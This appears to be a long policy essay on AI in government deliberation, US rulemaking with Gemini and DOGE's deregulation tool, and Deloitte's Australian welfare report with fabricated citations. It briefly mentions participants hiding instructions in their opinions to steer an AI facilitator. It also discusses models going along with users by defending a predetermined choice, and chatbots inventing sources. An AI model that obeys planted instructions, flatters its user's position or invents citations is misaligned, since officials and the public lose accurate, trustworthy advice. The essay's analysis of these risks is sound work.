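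The penalty largely disappeared among people who saw AI as beneficial and low in risk, or who thought it could have something like a personality. It was concentrated among people who were wary of AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new divide in participation, based on attitudes to AI rather than education or income. In a consultation on AI policy, such as Canada's, an AI facilitator would tend to put off the people whose objections the government most needed to hear.

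The result doesn't necessarily contradict the Habermas Machine's popularity, because the Germans read a description, while the British participants used the system and compared its text with a person's. Experience may well reduce the penalty, but people decide whether to join before they have any, so the German result is the better guide to who will turn up.

The AI's role also affects whether people consider its use legitimate. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors (2025)* describes an earlier German experiment, by Starke and Lünich, in which people considered AI in public administration more legitimate when it supported human decisions than when it replaced them. They consistently regarded fully automated decisions as illegitimate. Vendors' surveys are less informative. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* advertises that 83% of surveyed residents expected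 the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan, but this measures their hopes for the plan more than whether they considered the use of AI legitimate.

### Losing after an interview with an AI

A harder test is whether people accept a decision that goes against them. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI and Collective Decisions* with 181 American participants. About half first gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI about their lives and their views on subjects such as the minimum wage. A week later, everyone voted on three proposals, and the researchers arranged for each person to learn every time that their side had lost.

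Before learning the result, some people from each half saw a map that placed the interviewees by how strongly another model predicted they would support the proposal. They could click on a person to hear parts of the interview. Those who had given interviews could also find themselves on the map and dispute the prediction. The predictions were right 82% of the time on average. This lets participants check directly how the AI has interpreted their views, and the Habermas Machine's developers have suggested something similar for their own system.

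The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but didn't significantly increase their trust in the decision. The map increased trust by 0.71 standard deviations, but only by about 0.18 among people who had also given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had invested more in the process and so took defeat harder. If that is right, a government that interviews thousands of citizens and then overrules them without a good explanation could be worse off than one that interviewed no one.

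The study compared an AI interview with no interview, not with a human interviewer, so it doesn't contradict the German penalty. The researchers fixed every outcome and chose which interviewees to show on the map to match the announced result, so supporters of a proposal saw a crowd that opposed it and opponents saw the reverse. Several people who hadn't seen the map were rightly suspicious and called the process a black box, and one said it was rigged. Those who saw the map trusted the process more. This is an unintended warning that a convincing display of other people's views can make a process seem more legitimate whether or not it deserves to.

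### Whether the agreement is manufactured

Several critics think such systems produce consensus instead of finding it. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the Habermas Machine overvalues agreement, keeps participation private and reduces people to writing and rating opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the philosopher Volpe's related point that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be steered towards consensus.

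Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view, and that people may endorse one because it fairly describes what they still disagree about. This is a good answer in principle, but it makes the endorsement scores harder to interpret. A high score could mean that five people agree on the voting age, or that they disagree about it but think the statement describes their disagreement fairly.

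Another objection is that people may defer to the machine because they think it is objective. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this in *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, participants may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method. The participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. Researchers could test the objection by telling half the groups that a person had written them. The German results suggest that an AI label would put some people off, so the label could lower trust instead of raising it.

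Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, makes a different version of the charge against Polis, arguing that it creates "illusions of consensus" by treating a pattern in the votes as an agreement between people. A Dutch civic association stopped using Polis after one trial because it saw no connection between the statements the software labelled as consensus. The association had a point, because if 80% of residents want a new riverfront and 80% want lower taxes, both statements are popular, but nobody has agreed on how to have both.

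The main defence is that participants can criticize the text and reject it. There is good evidence that their criticism makes a difference. Between 64% and 68% of participants preferred the revised statement to the first one. In a separate test, groups also ranked statements that took account of their critiques above statements that ignored them, so they didn't prefer the revision just because they had worked on it.

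Participants' power to reject is weaker, because a ranking always has a winner even if the whole group dislikes every draft. Participants can give the winner a low rating, but that only helps if whoever publishes the statement also publishes the ratings. Participants also couldn't change the question. An LLM generated the questions for the experiments, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. A group that thinks the real issue is something else can say so only in a critique.

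Both powers shrink as the group grows. The developers warn that a statement meant to please thousands of people could be short and bland. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the text at every level, which would make the result easier to trace. But one person's objection at one table would have to survive three rounds of compromise. Hostile participants could also try to redirect the result by hiding instructions in their opinions, a risk that *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* examines.

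On this evidence, "manufactured" is too strong for a text that five people have read, criticized and voted on. The word fits better when officials present such a text as the view of the public, or drop the record of who disagreed. In the voting-age example, a minister who hears only that the group chose statement B would think all five people wanted to start with local elections. An honest report would add that B was one person's first choice, two wanted to go further and two wanted no change, and would give each side's reasons in its own words.

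## US agencies drafting regulations with AI

People in a Habermas Machine group can criticize and reject the text an AI has written for them. But the preamble to a US regulation, often much longer than the rule itself, is supposed to explain a choice the agency has already made. In it, the agency sets out its evidence, answers significant comments and gives its reasons. Courts judge the rule largely by that explanation, and at least one federal department has planned to have an LLM write most of it.

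### Gemini at the Department of Transportation

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation (DOT), including senior lawyers and rule writers, watched a demonstration of the department's version of Google's Gemini. ProPublica reconstructed the event a month later from internal records and interviews with six staff members. The presenter asked the audience for a topic on which DOT might need a rule and typed keywords into Gemini, which produced a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. One attendee recalled that the document lacked the binding regulatory text.

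Staff members' recollections and notes from a later meeting give the outline of the plan:

- Gemini would do 80% to 90% of the writing, and staff would do the rest, including catching the model's errors.
- A first draft would take no more than 20 minutes.
- A proposal would go from idea to the White House office that reviews regulations in 30 days. Complex rules can now take months or years to write.

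According to the meeting notes, DOT's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules that were "good enough" and spoke of "flooding the zone". The presenter reportedly called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". Zerzan's remarks are more worrying, because a general counsel is normally responsible for ensuring that rules survive in court.

ProPublica found only one rule that DOT had already drafted with AI, an unpublished one from the Federal Aviation Administration, and didn't identify it. Some staff were alarmed because DOT's rules cover safety matters, including aircraft and gas pipelines. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. DOT had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people were left to check the drafts.

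Some of this may be salesmanship. The 80% to 90% figure comes from one attendee's memory of a sales pitch. Two senior technology officials in the administration also doubted DOT's claim to be leading a wider effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

DOT's own AI policy, issued in July, is more careful (US Department of Transportation, 2026). It requires more oversight the more often the department uses an AI system and the more impact the system has, so an aviation safety rule should get a great deal of oversight. In August, Bloomberg reported that DOT was also using AI agents to sort public comments, according to an excerpt in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

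### A tool for deleting rules

In July 2025, the Washington Post obtained slides about an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Trump had set up that year. According to the excerpt in beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*, the tool would review about 200,000 federal regulations and identify roughly 100,000 that the law no longer required. The government would eliminate those by January 2026.

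According to the slides described in Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had already let the tool judge 1,083 sections of its rules, and the tool had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Three HUD employees confirmed that their department had used it.

Documents that the campaign group Democracy Forward obtained under freedom of information law show how HUD was meant to use the tool, which was called SweetREX there. According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, the model would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each regulation, lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision.

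People were formally in charge throughout, but the instructions made elimination "the default case", and anyone who disagreed had to enter a reason in a spreadsheet. An official with a hundred regulations to review therefore had to justify keeping, but not deleting, a ban on sex discrimination in mortgage assistance.

The slides also included an estimate that the tool would cut the time for reviewing more than 100,000 public comments from 36 hours to 2.4. Thirty-six hours allows about 1.3 seconds per comment, which is too little time to read them unless nearly all are copies. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that this work often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to issue quickly. A realistic baseline would have made the saving look even larger, which suggests that whoever wrote the slides didn't know what the review involved.

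The effect on actual rules is unknown. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, noted in early 2026 that the expected mass deregulation hadn't happened. The HUD documents don't show whether the department changed any rule because of SweetREX, and HUD's public inventory of AI uses doesn't list the tool.

### The case for faster drafting

Finding outdated rules is probably the best use of AI in this area. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* argues that a model can search the whole federal code for duplicate rules and rules that stray from their statutes, then point staff to them. The National Academy of Public Administration says software that tags regulations by meaning could also show where agencies need to coordinate and help the public find the parts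 that affect them. An official can check these results fairly easily, for example by comparing two supposedly duplicate clauses.

Faster drafting can also help the public, because people go without a safety rule's protection while it is being written. With Zerzan's 20-minute draft, a careful department could use nearly all of the 30 days for evidence and alternatives. A model can also keep defined terms consistent across 300 pages, which is tedious work for a lawyer. John Nay and Troy Paredes go further in *How Regulators Can Use AI* (2025), arguing that AI could compare far more variables and assumptions than people can when estimating a rule's effects.

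Few defenders propose removing people altogether. Ascher and Lewis quote DOGE's former general counsel, who wrote that human lawyers and policy experts would still have "substantial work" to do after using every available AI tool. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says people must still supervise and contribute throughout its AI-assisted processing of comments.

Skerry (2026), writing for the consumer group Public Citizen in *Don't Believe the Hype*, rejects even this. Skerry argues that checking a body of evidence compiled by AI, including for omissions, would probably take longer than having experts compile it. This is plausible for toxicology studies, where only an expert will notice what is missing, but much less so for a plain-English summary of a finished rule. Skerry also likens AI to the predictive text on a phone, which badly underrates current models. Better models will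 weaken the objections based on error, but a court reviewing a rule looks for more than accurate text.

### What a court looks for

The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case involved DOT. In 1981 its road safety agency dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, after concluding that most manufacturers would fit belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court held the repeal arbitrary in *State Farm* (1983), partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court found that the agency hadn't thought the question through, without deciding that airbags were the better policy. It also held that an agency needs good reasons for repealing a rule, just as it does for adopting one, so HUD's "default case" for deletion has no basis in this test.

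As Ascher and Lewis set out, a rule fails under *State Farm* if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider;
- entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence; or
- gave an explanation too implausible to be a product of expertise.

The agency must also answer significant comments, and a court judges the rule on the reasons the agency gave at the time, not on ones its lawyers think of later. Those reasons must be the agency's real ones. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had wanted the question first and contrived the reason afterwards.

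*AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) compares decisions made with opaque AI systems to this problem of pretext, since in both the stated reason may differ from the actual one. The comparison is useful but understates the difficulty, because an official who uses a pretext is hiding a real reason, while there may be no real reason behind an explanation drafted by a model.

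According to The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, the head of the EPA could not lawfully tighten the ozone standard by citing only ChatGPT's reasons, because officials would need a thorough record showing that they had reviewed the evidence. Such open reliance on ChatGPT would be easy to deal with, but a sensible agency would publish the reasons as its own.

### A preamble for a choice nobody made

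Suppose a rule requires owners of rail tank cars that carry chlorine to inspect the valves every 12 months, and DOT wants to reduce the cost. An official with a month to deliver asks Gemini for a proposal that extends the interval to 24 months. The official picked 24 as a placeholder and expected somebody to revisit it, but nobody does. Gemini writes 60 tidy pages, the public comments, and Gemini drafts the replies. The final preamble includes these four sentences:

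| Sentence in the preamble | What actually happened | Would a court notice? |
|---|---|---|
| "Inspection data show that valves rarely fail within two years." | The study covered only a newer type of valve | Probably, if an opponent reads the study |
| "Existing leak-detection rules address the concern about corrosion in hot climates." | No engineer read the comment about corrosion | Only if those rules don't address it |
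| "The Department considered intervals of 18, 24 and 36 months." | Gemini produced cost estimates for all three, and nobody looked at them | Probably not, because the estimates are on file |
| "On balance, 24 months best serves safety and economy." | The number was a placeholder | Almost certainly not |

The first sentence contains the kind of mistake that people also make. A rail union could find it, and a better model would be less likely to make it.

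The second is riskier for the agency. Ascher and Lewis cite a federal appeals court's warning that an agency may breach its duty to consider comments by relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries. They argue that approving a model's replies without any independent reading of the comments could also breach that duty. But a judge who sees a relevant and accurate reply has little reason to ask whether a person read the comment.

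Better models make the last two sentences harder to spot as faulty. If Gemini's estimates are sound, the file contains everything the road safety agency lacked in 1981, including the alternatives, but no official compared them and preferred 24 months. Data can't settle that choice. If an 18-month interval would prevent one more chlorine leak every ten years, somebody has to decide whether that is worth the extra inspections. The preamble uses the words "on balance" although nobody made that judgement, and people who live beside the tracks have no way to know this.

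Civil servants have always written justifications for choices their superiors had already made. But a drafter who can't make a decent case for 24 months will usually tell the superior, who then has to reconsider. A model told to defend 24 months will more often produce an argument anyway. Ascher and Lewis worry about this tendency to go along with the user, and one of FedScoop's sources raised the same concern about SweetREX. The effort of writing a preamble used to expose some weak decisions before the public saw them, and a 20-minute draft removes much of that effort.

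Courts also presume that officials did their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence that they didn't, a doctrine called the presumption of regularity. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, challenges this in a forthcoming paper, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Dooling accepts that AI can legitimately help with rulemaking, but calls policy decisions "human terrain". Keeping the authorship of rules secret may have been acceptable while agencies could be trusted to control the writing. Their use of contractors had already weakened that trust, and in Dooling's view AI destroys it. That may go too far, since plenty of officials will read every line before they sign, though a judge can't tell from a rule's preamble which ones did.

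### The nearest court ruling

No court appears to have ruled yet on the use of AI in making a federal rule. The closest decision, from May 2026, is about National Endowment for the Humanities grants. DOGE staff had used ChatGPT to identify grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and the government terminated more than 1,400 awards. Bloomberg (2026) reports that a former DOGE employee testified to never defining "DEI" for ChatGPT and not knowing how it interpreted the term.

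Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan found the terminations unlawful. According to Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros*, she held that relying on ChatGPT's very short explanations in this way was arbitrary and capricious. The law firm Sidley, in its *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), reads the ruling as criticizing the staff for giving the model too little guidance, not properly reviewing its answers and not understanding how it had reached them.

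The ruling is a warning to agencies that approve AI output without much thought, but it is of limited help with the tank cars. The grant explanations were obviously thin, while a 60-page preamble looks careful. McMahon could also reconstruct what had happened because the prompts and outputs had become evidence, whereas in a challenge to a rule the judge may never see them.

### Prompts, drafts and the record

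The Federal Records Act governs which records agencies must keep, and separate rules on the administrative record govern what a court sees.

Under the National Archives' August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform doesn't in itself create a federal record. A prompt probably becomes one if an employee saves it in an agency system and either circulates it or uses it for official business. Preliminary drafts that nobody circulates may not count as records. Some drafts that do count are "intermediary" records, which the agency may destroy once it has created the next document.

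This treats a prompt much like a rough note, which is reasonable because nobody needs an archive of every question a civil servant types. But in the tank-car example, the request for 24 months is the best evidence that nobody chose the number. If the official never saved or shared it, DOT might have no duty under the Act to keep it. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies which create no records of their AI use effectively shield their decisions from oversight. The guidance covers only the Federal Records Act, so it doesn't determine what an agency must preserve for a lawsuit.

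Courts generally leave internal drafts and discussions out of the administrative record so that officials can speak frankly, and they consider material outside the record only if there is strong evidence of bad faith. Under that approach, Gemini's drafts would be left out, as a junior lawyer's would.

The argument for including some AI material is that agencies must already disclose the critical facts behind a proposed rule and explain the assumptions and methods of any computer model they use, as Ascher points out in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*. The cost estimates for 18, 24 and 36 months fit that description well, so DOT should have to explain how it prompted Gemini for them and checked the results. A prompt to tidy up a paragraph doesn't fit it. Ascher concedes that the disclosure rules may not cover every use of AI.

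The request for a draft defending 24 months falls between the two. It contains no data or method, so a court would probably treat it as part of an ordinary draft, even though the judge would learn more from it than from anything else in the file. No court seems to have ruled on this question.

The agency itself may not know enough to explain the model. A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, argues that tools like SweetREX create a conflict between rulemaking law, which requires transparency, and purchasing rules designed for quick commercial deals. Private companies build much of the underlying technology, and those deals often don't include a thorough audit.

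### Finding out which rules used AI

Current guidance does little to reveal when agencies draft rules with AI. The White House budget office (OMB) told agencies in April 2025 to adopt AI faster. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) explains that agencies must also list their uses of AI each year. DOT last updated its list in October 2026. But a list needn't name the rules involved, and HUD's didn't include SweetREX. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, has suggested only that agencies "might prioritize transparency" for purposes such as outside review.

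Dooling calls the result an information gap. To challenge a rule over the agency's use of AI, an opponent has to know about that use, but agencies don't acknowledge using AI for specific rules, and readers can't tell from the text. The lack of court rulings is therefore weak evidence that agencies are using AI lawfully.

Outsiders have tried two ways around this. Ascher's organization, Governing for Impact, submitted a comment on a proposed civil service rule asking whether the agency had used AI, with what prompts, and how staff had checked the output. Anyone can submit such a comment, and Ascher thinks agencies probably have to give a reasoned reply. Student Defense, a legal group, has taken the slower route of suing for records. It sued the Education Department in October 2025 for records about AI and public comments. According to Student Defense (2026), it sued again after the department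 left further requests, including two about AI in rulemaking, unanswered for about three months, well past the legal deadline of 20 working days.

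## Deloitte's report to the Australian government: fabricated sources and who answers for them

Outsiders can seldom tell whether AI helped to write an American regulation, but they discovered that it had helped with Deloitte's paid advice to the Australian government because some of the cited sources didn't exist. Deloitte corrected the references and insisted that the recommendations still stood. Letters and emails released since then show how far that is true.

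### What the department bought

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalizes unemployed people who don't meet the conditions of their benefits, often by automatically suspending payments. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to check whether the IT system behind the framework followed the law and the department's own policy. Deloitte delivered a Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a 237-page final report in July. *Deloitte’s AI slip-up reveals bigger threat to consulting firms* (Jones, 2025) reports that Deloitte charged about A$440,000.

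The review was critical of the system. Brookes reports in *Senate demands release of welfare tech probe* that the review recommended dismantling parts of the system, and that the Senate ordered the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, to hand the review over. When the final report came out in August, ACOSS (2025), which represents Australian welfare charities, cited it in calling for an immediate end to the framework.

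### Books, speeches and sections of law that don't exist

On 22 August the Australian Financial Review asked DEWR about references that Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, could not trace. DEWR (2025) later released documents under freedom of information law, including the newspaper's questions and a spreadsheet that goes through the footnotes one by one.

| What Deloitte cited | What exists |
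|---|---|
| A 2021 book by Lisa Burton Crawford about Centrelink, the welfare agency (six footnotes) | Crawford never wrote it |
| A 2012 article by Carolyn Adams about social security | Nothing under that title |
| A 2024 article by Terry Carney | A real article in the same journal issue, with a different title |
| A speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry" | A Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes, but no such speech that DEWR could find |
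| Two sentences by a judge in the Amato case | A court order without those sentences, or the paragraphs they supposedly came from |
| Sections 42UC to 42UO of the main social security Act | No such sections |

The Amato case challenged Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. The invented quotation has the judge saying that officials need evidence of a debt before reducing someone's benefits. That sounds like something a judge would say, which made the fabrication hard to spot.

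The spreadsheet marks more than 40 entries in the final report for review. Many of the problems were small, such as a wrong year, but about 25 of the 141 footnotes cited something that DEWR couldn't find or that didn't exist. Two footnotes had links ending in stray text such as "+2" and "+10", which looks like it came from the source labels that chatbots attach to their answers.

### Disclosing the wrong use of AI

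Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance, which manages the government's consultancy contracts. DEWR had agreed that an LLM could help analyse the system's code. Just before delivery, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI tool, to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to "complete and format citations". These later uses produced the errors. Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the output in line with the firm's policies but missed some mistakes.

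Deloitte also told Finance that it had informed DEWR of the cause. A second set of released documents contradicts this (DEWR, 2025). The deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, wrote on 8 September that no one had ever told the department that AI was responsible. Rishniw also asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee, and Deloitte did.

The corrected report of 26 September disclosed the use of AI, but apparently not the use that had caused the errors. In a covering letter, Deloitte said it had updated the methodology to record the "agreed use" of an LLM, meaning the code analysis. The letter lists no disclosure about citations or the case summary. According to the newspaper's account, *Deloitte AI report* (2025), the new passage names GPT-4o and says that DEWR licensed and hosted it. A reader who had heard about the invented books could easily conclude that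 the department's own software had produced them.

DEWR's first notice about the new version, in its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), mentioned "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", although Deloitte had also rewritten the Amato summary in the main text. DEWR replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 without specifying what had changed.

In October Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologized in a letter to DEWR's secretary. Deloitte (2025) now accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", which is hard to reconcile with what it had told Finance six weeks earlier. In December Accounting Times' *Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm* (2025) relayed a report that the responsible partner was retiring from the partnership.

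### What is left of the recommendations

The corrected version of Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025) maintains that the changes "in no way impact or affect" its findings and recommendations. Rudge argued that nobody could trust recommendations produced this way.

Deloitte has a reasonable case on the technical findings. The fabricated references don't affect whether the software suspends payments that the law protects, and DEWR can check that by testing the code. The newspaper asked about the references and the court case, not the code analysis.

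But Deloitte was supposed to compare the system with social security law, and one of its footnotes cited nonexistent sections of the main Act. The analysts may well have worked from the real Act and introduced the error later by using AI on the footnote, but a reader of the report can't tell whether they did.

The defence is weaker for the recommendations. Deloitte cited Carney's article in support of a strategy for developing the system, which included building it from separate modules. The newspaper pointed out that the real article argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", or overly rigid conditions on benefits. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic", saying that a modular system would make it easier to bring in human assessment. Deloitte's argument for modules is a good one, but Carney's article adds little to it.

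Some of the replacement sources raise the same doubt. The nonexistent Crawford book may be a garbled version of a real source, since Crawford co-wrote the chapter that replaced it, which has the same publisher and year. But the original footnotes cited six different page ranges, while Deloitte's list of corrections gave the same chapter six times without page numbers. Deloitte replaced the missing Adams article on social security with one about the structure of the Information Commissioner's office, published two years later in a different journal. Deloitte seems to have found a new source for an existing sentence rather than corrected the original reference.

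Removing a source should weaken any conclusion that depends on it. Deloitte removed several and said its recommendations were unaffected, so they must have rested on other evidence, on its consultants' experience or on very little. Experienced consultants' opinions are worth something without footnotes, but the footnotes made those opinions look like independent scholars' conclusions, which a minister might reasonably weigh differently.

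The corrected footnotes don't show which claims anyone has checked. DEWR's spreadsheet records whether each source exists, but has no column for whether the source supports the sentence that cites it. The spreadsheet also marks several interview records as accurate while noting that they are "held on file" and not public.

### Who could have caught the errors

| Who | What they could have checked | What they did |
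|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Every source, the quotation and its own use of AI | Reviewed the AI's output but missed many errors |
| DEWR | A sample of footnotes before accepting the report | Tested links and listed the broken ones as formatting issues |
| The minister | Whether officials had verified the evidence behind each major recommendation | The released documents don't show |

Deloitte bears most of the responsibility. It chose the sources, knew how it had used AI and was paid to get the report right. It was also slow to find out how much was wrong. On 22 August it assured DEWR that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the newspaper found the invented quotation in the main text.

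DEWR came close to catching the problem three days before delivery, when an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included broken links in 11 footnotes, three of which led to a "page not found" error. The nonexistent books and articles had no links, so this check couldn't have exposed them. Looking up ten footnotes at random would have taken perhaps an hour, with a better than 80% chance of turning up at least one source that DEWR later couldn't find.

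Officials can check whether a book exists without compromising a consultant's independence, which the department could say it had paid for. The Department of Finance's *Use of consultants* (2026) defines a consultancy partly by its independent view, which the consultant normally develops without the department's direct supervision. Officials would defeat that purpose if they rewrote the conclusions.

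Rishworth could hardly have been expected to look up footnotes, but a minister can ask who has checked the evidence and whether another source supports the same conclusion. In this case one did. A week before the report came out, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had found that the government had failed to implement the law correctly. The minister also has to answer to Parliament for what the government does with the advice. DEWR planned a gradual restart of the framework from 26 October 2026, according to People Matters' *Australia to restart targeted compliance framework from October 2026*.

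People whose benefits depend on the framework can do little to hold the consultants accountable. In the original Statement of Assurance, Deloitte accepted "no duty of care" to anyone except the government and told others not to rely on the document. DEWR published the report anyway, and a welfare organization relied on it. If Deloitte owes those readers no duty of care, the department is the last body that can check the report on their behalf.

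### A Canadian case and the new contract rules

Deloitte's Canadian business had the same problem with a C$1.6 million health workforce plan it produced for Newfoundland and Labrador. Brake (2026) reports in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* that at least four of the plan's citations didn't exist. The health department stood by the plan on the grounds that its main value lay in a forecasting model, which the citations hadn't affected. That defence is more plausible than the Australian one if the model works, since anyone with the data can compare its forecasts with what happens. The province changed its policy on disclosing AI in procurement. The accountants' regulator said it couldn't investigate because the Deloitte company that signed the contract was a consultancy, not a registered accounting firm.

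These two reports show that a large fee and a well-known name don't prevent such errors, but two reports from one brand are too few to show how common the errors are.

Australia had model contract clauses that could have helped. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* describes a requirement that suppliers get written approval before using an AI system. But the clauses weren't compulsory when the government issued them in mid-2025 (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, *New model clauses for AI*, 2025), and Deloitte had signed its contract months earlier.

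The Department of Finance's new templates for hiring consultants require the buyer to either consent to AI or forbid it. If the buyer consents, the consultant may use only approved systems, must check their output and must keep detailed records. These rules address what happened at DEWR, which approved one use of AI while Deloitte's staff added others. The government also plans clauses that keep consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*.

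IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that Finance requires its own staff to disclose AI use that significantly influences policy advice, but not routine drafting or summarizing that a staff member reviews and approves. Formatting citations and shortening a case summary sound routine, and Deloitte says its staff reviewed both. An official who made the same mistake might therefore not have had to disclose using AI.

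The other gap is in public reporting. The finance minister regularly reports to the Senate on suppliers' breaches of their code of conduct, but only for consultancy contracts worth A$2 million or more, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026). The first three reports listed no breaches. Deloitte's A$440,000 contract was too small to be included.

### Is AI-written advice any good?

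The errors in one report are weak evidence of how AI-written advice generally compares with what officials write. Laura Gilbert, who led data science at 10 Downing Street and later the Incubator for AI, thinks the human standard is often dismal. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) recalls watching "four blokes from the same school" create a policy overnight over pizza and beer, ready to announce in the morning. Gilbert argues that policies nearly always fail because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws.

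One of Gilbert's examples is a 2022 order that stopped English and Welsh prison staff from calling prisoners "residents". Ministers apparently didn't consult decades of research on how labels affect people leaving prison. Gilbert concedes that no clean study shows calling prisoners "residents" reduces reoffending, but argues that a good process would have found the research and weighed it openly. This is a strong case for AI, because a current model could find the main studies in minutes and summarize their limits.

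Gilbert's larger example supports AI less well. In 2014 the UK government began handing much of the probation service to private companies, which it would pay partly according to reoffending rates. The data took two years to arrive and couldn't be attributed to a single company. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. Ministers could have learned about the flaw in the payment scheme from a model, but also from probation staff, who had objected. The government went ahead without a pilot.

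AI can also help officials avoid awkward questions. The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026) reports that Tasmanian officials called a hotel developer's job figures "reasonable" after using Microsoft's Copilot, although the state's treasury had questioned those figures.

Governments are already using AI for this work. Australia's Department of Finance (2026) had 34 approved AI uses in May, including drafting policy reviews and supporting briefings, each with an accountable official. The list shows who is responsible, but not how good the results are. In Britain, Nesta has tried Policy Atlas, its tool for finding and combining evidence, on live policy questions with 40 users at the health department and ten elsewhere. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes gathering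 usage data, comments and interviews. This is a sensible way to improve the tool, but it can't show whether the briefs were more accurate or complete than what officials would have written without it.

A better test would be to give officials and a model the same questions and deadline, then have experts rate the briefs without knowing who wrote them. The officials' briefs should be ordinary ones, since Gilbert is right that real policymaking often falls well short of the ideal. Someone would also have to check every source and list the options each brief left out. Deloitte's report got past the firm's reviewers and the department's, so it might have scored well with experts who didn't look up the footnotes.

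### What better models will fix

MyAssist ran on two old models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Some of the failures in the Deloitte case should become rare as models improve, but others won't.

| Problem | Do better models help? |
|---|---|
| Invented books and quotations | Yes, especially if the model can search for each source |
| A real source that doesn't support the claim | Often, if somebody asks the model to compare the two |
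| A source added after the conclusion | Not much, because a better model finds a more convincing one |
| AI use that nobody disclosed | No |
| A choice of values that nobody stated | Only if somebody asks for it |

Rudge noticed the problem because the sources didn't exist. If a better model had found a real article that roughly fitted each sentence, the recommendations would have been no better supported, but the problem would have been much harder to notice.

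The choice of values is even harder to see. In defending its design, Deloitte suggested "varying levels of automation depending on case complexity". Suppose the government follows this advice and has people review only the complex cases before the system suspends a payment. Suppose also that in 50 of 1,000 simple cases, the person had a good reason for missing their appointment. Reviewing all 1,000 at A$40 each would cost A$40,000, or A$800 for every wrongful suspension prevented.

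Someone who has gone without rent money for a fortnight will probably think A$800 is cheap, but a treasury official may disagree. A better model can calculate the figure more reliably and, if asked, argue both sides. But even if every footnote is genuine, a brief that only recommends "focusing human review on complex cases" may lead the minister to accept 50 wrongful suspensions without realizing it.

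## Which parts of the work need a human author: the legal and philosophical arguments

Ministers rarely write any part of the reports and regulations they approve. Courts accepted this long before software did any of the work, but they also limited how much a decision-maker may leave to others.

### "The one who decides must hear"

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture fixed the maximum fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The agents sued. They alleged that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence or their arguments, and knew the case only from talking to staff. An Acting Secretary had listened to the oral argument but took no responsibility for the decision.

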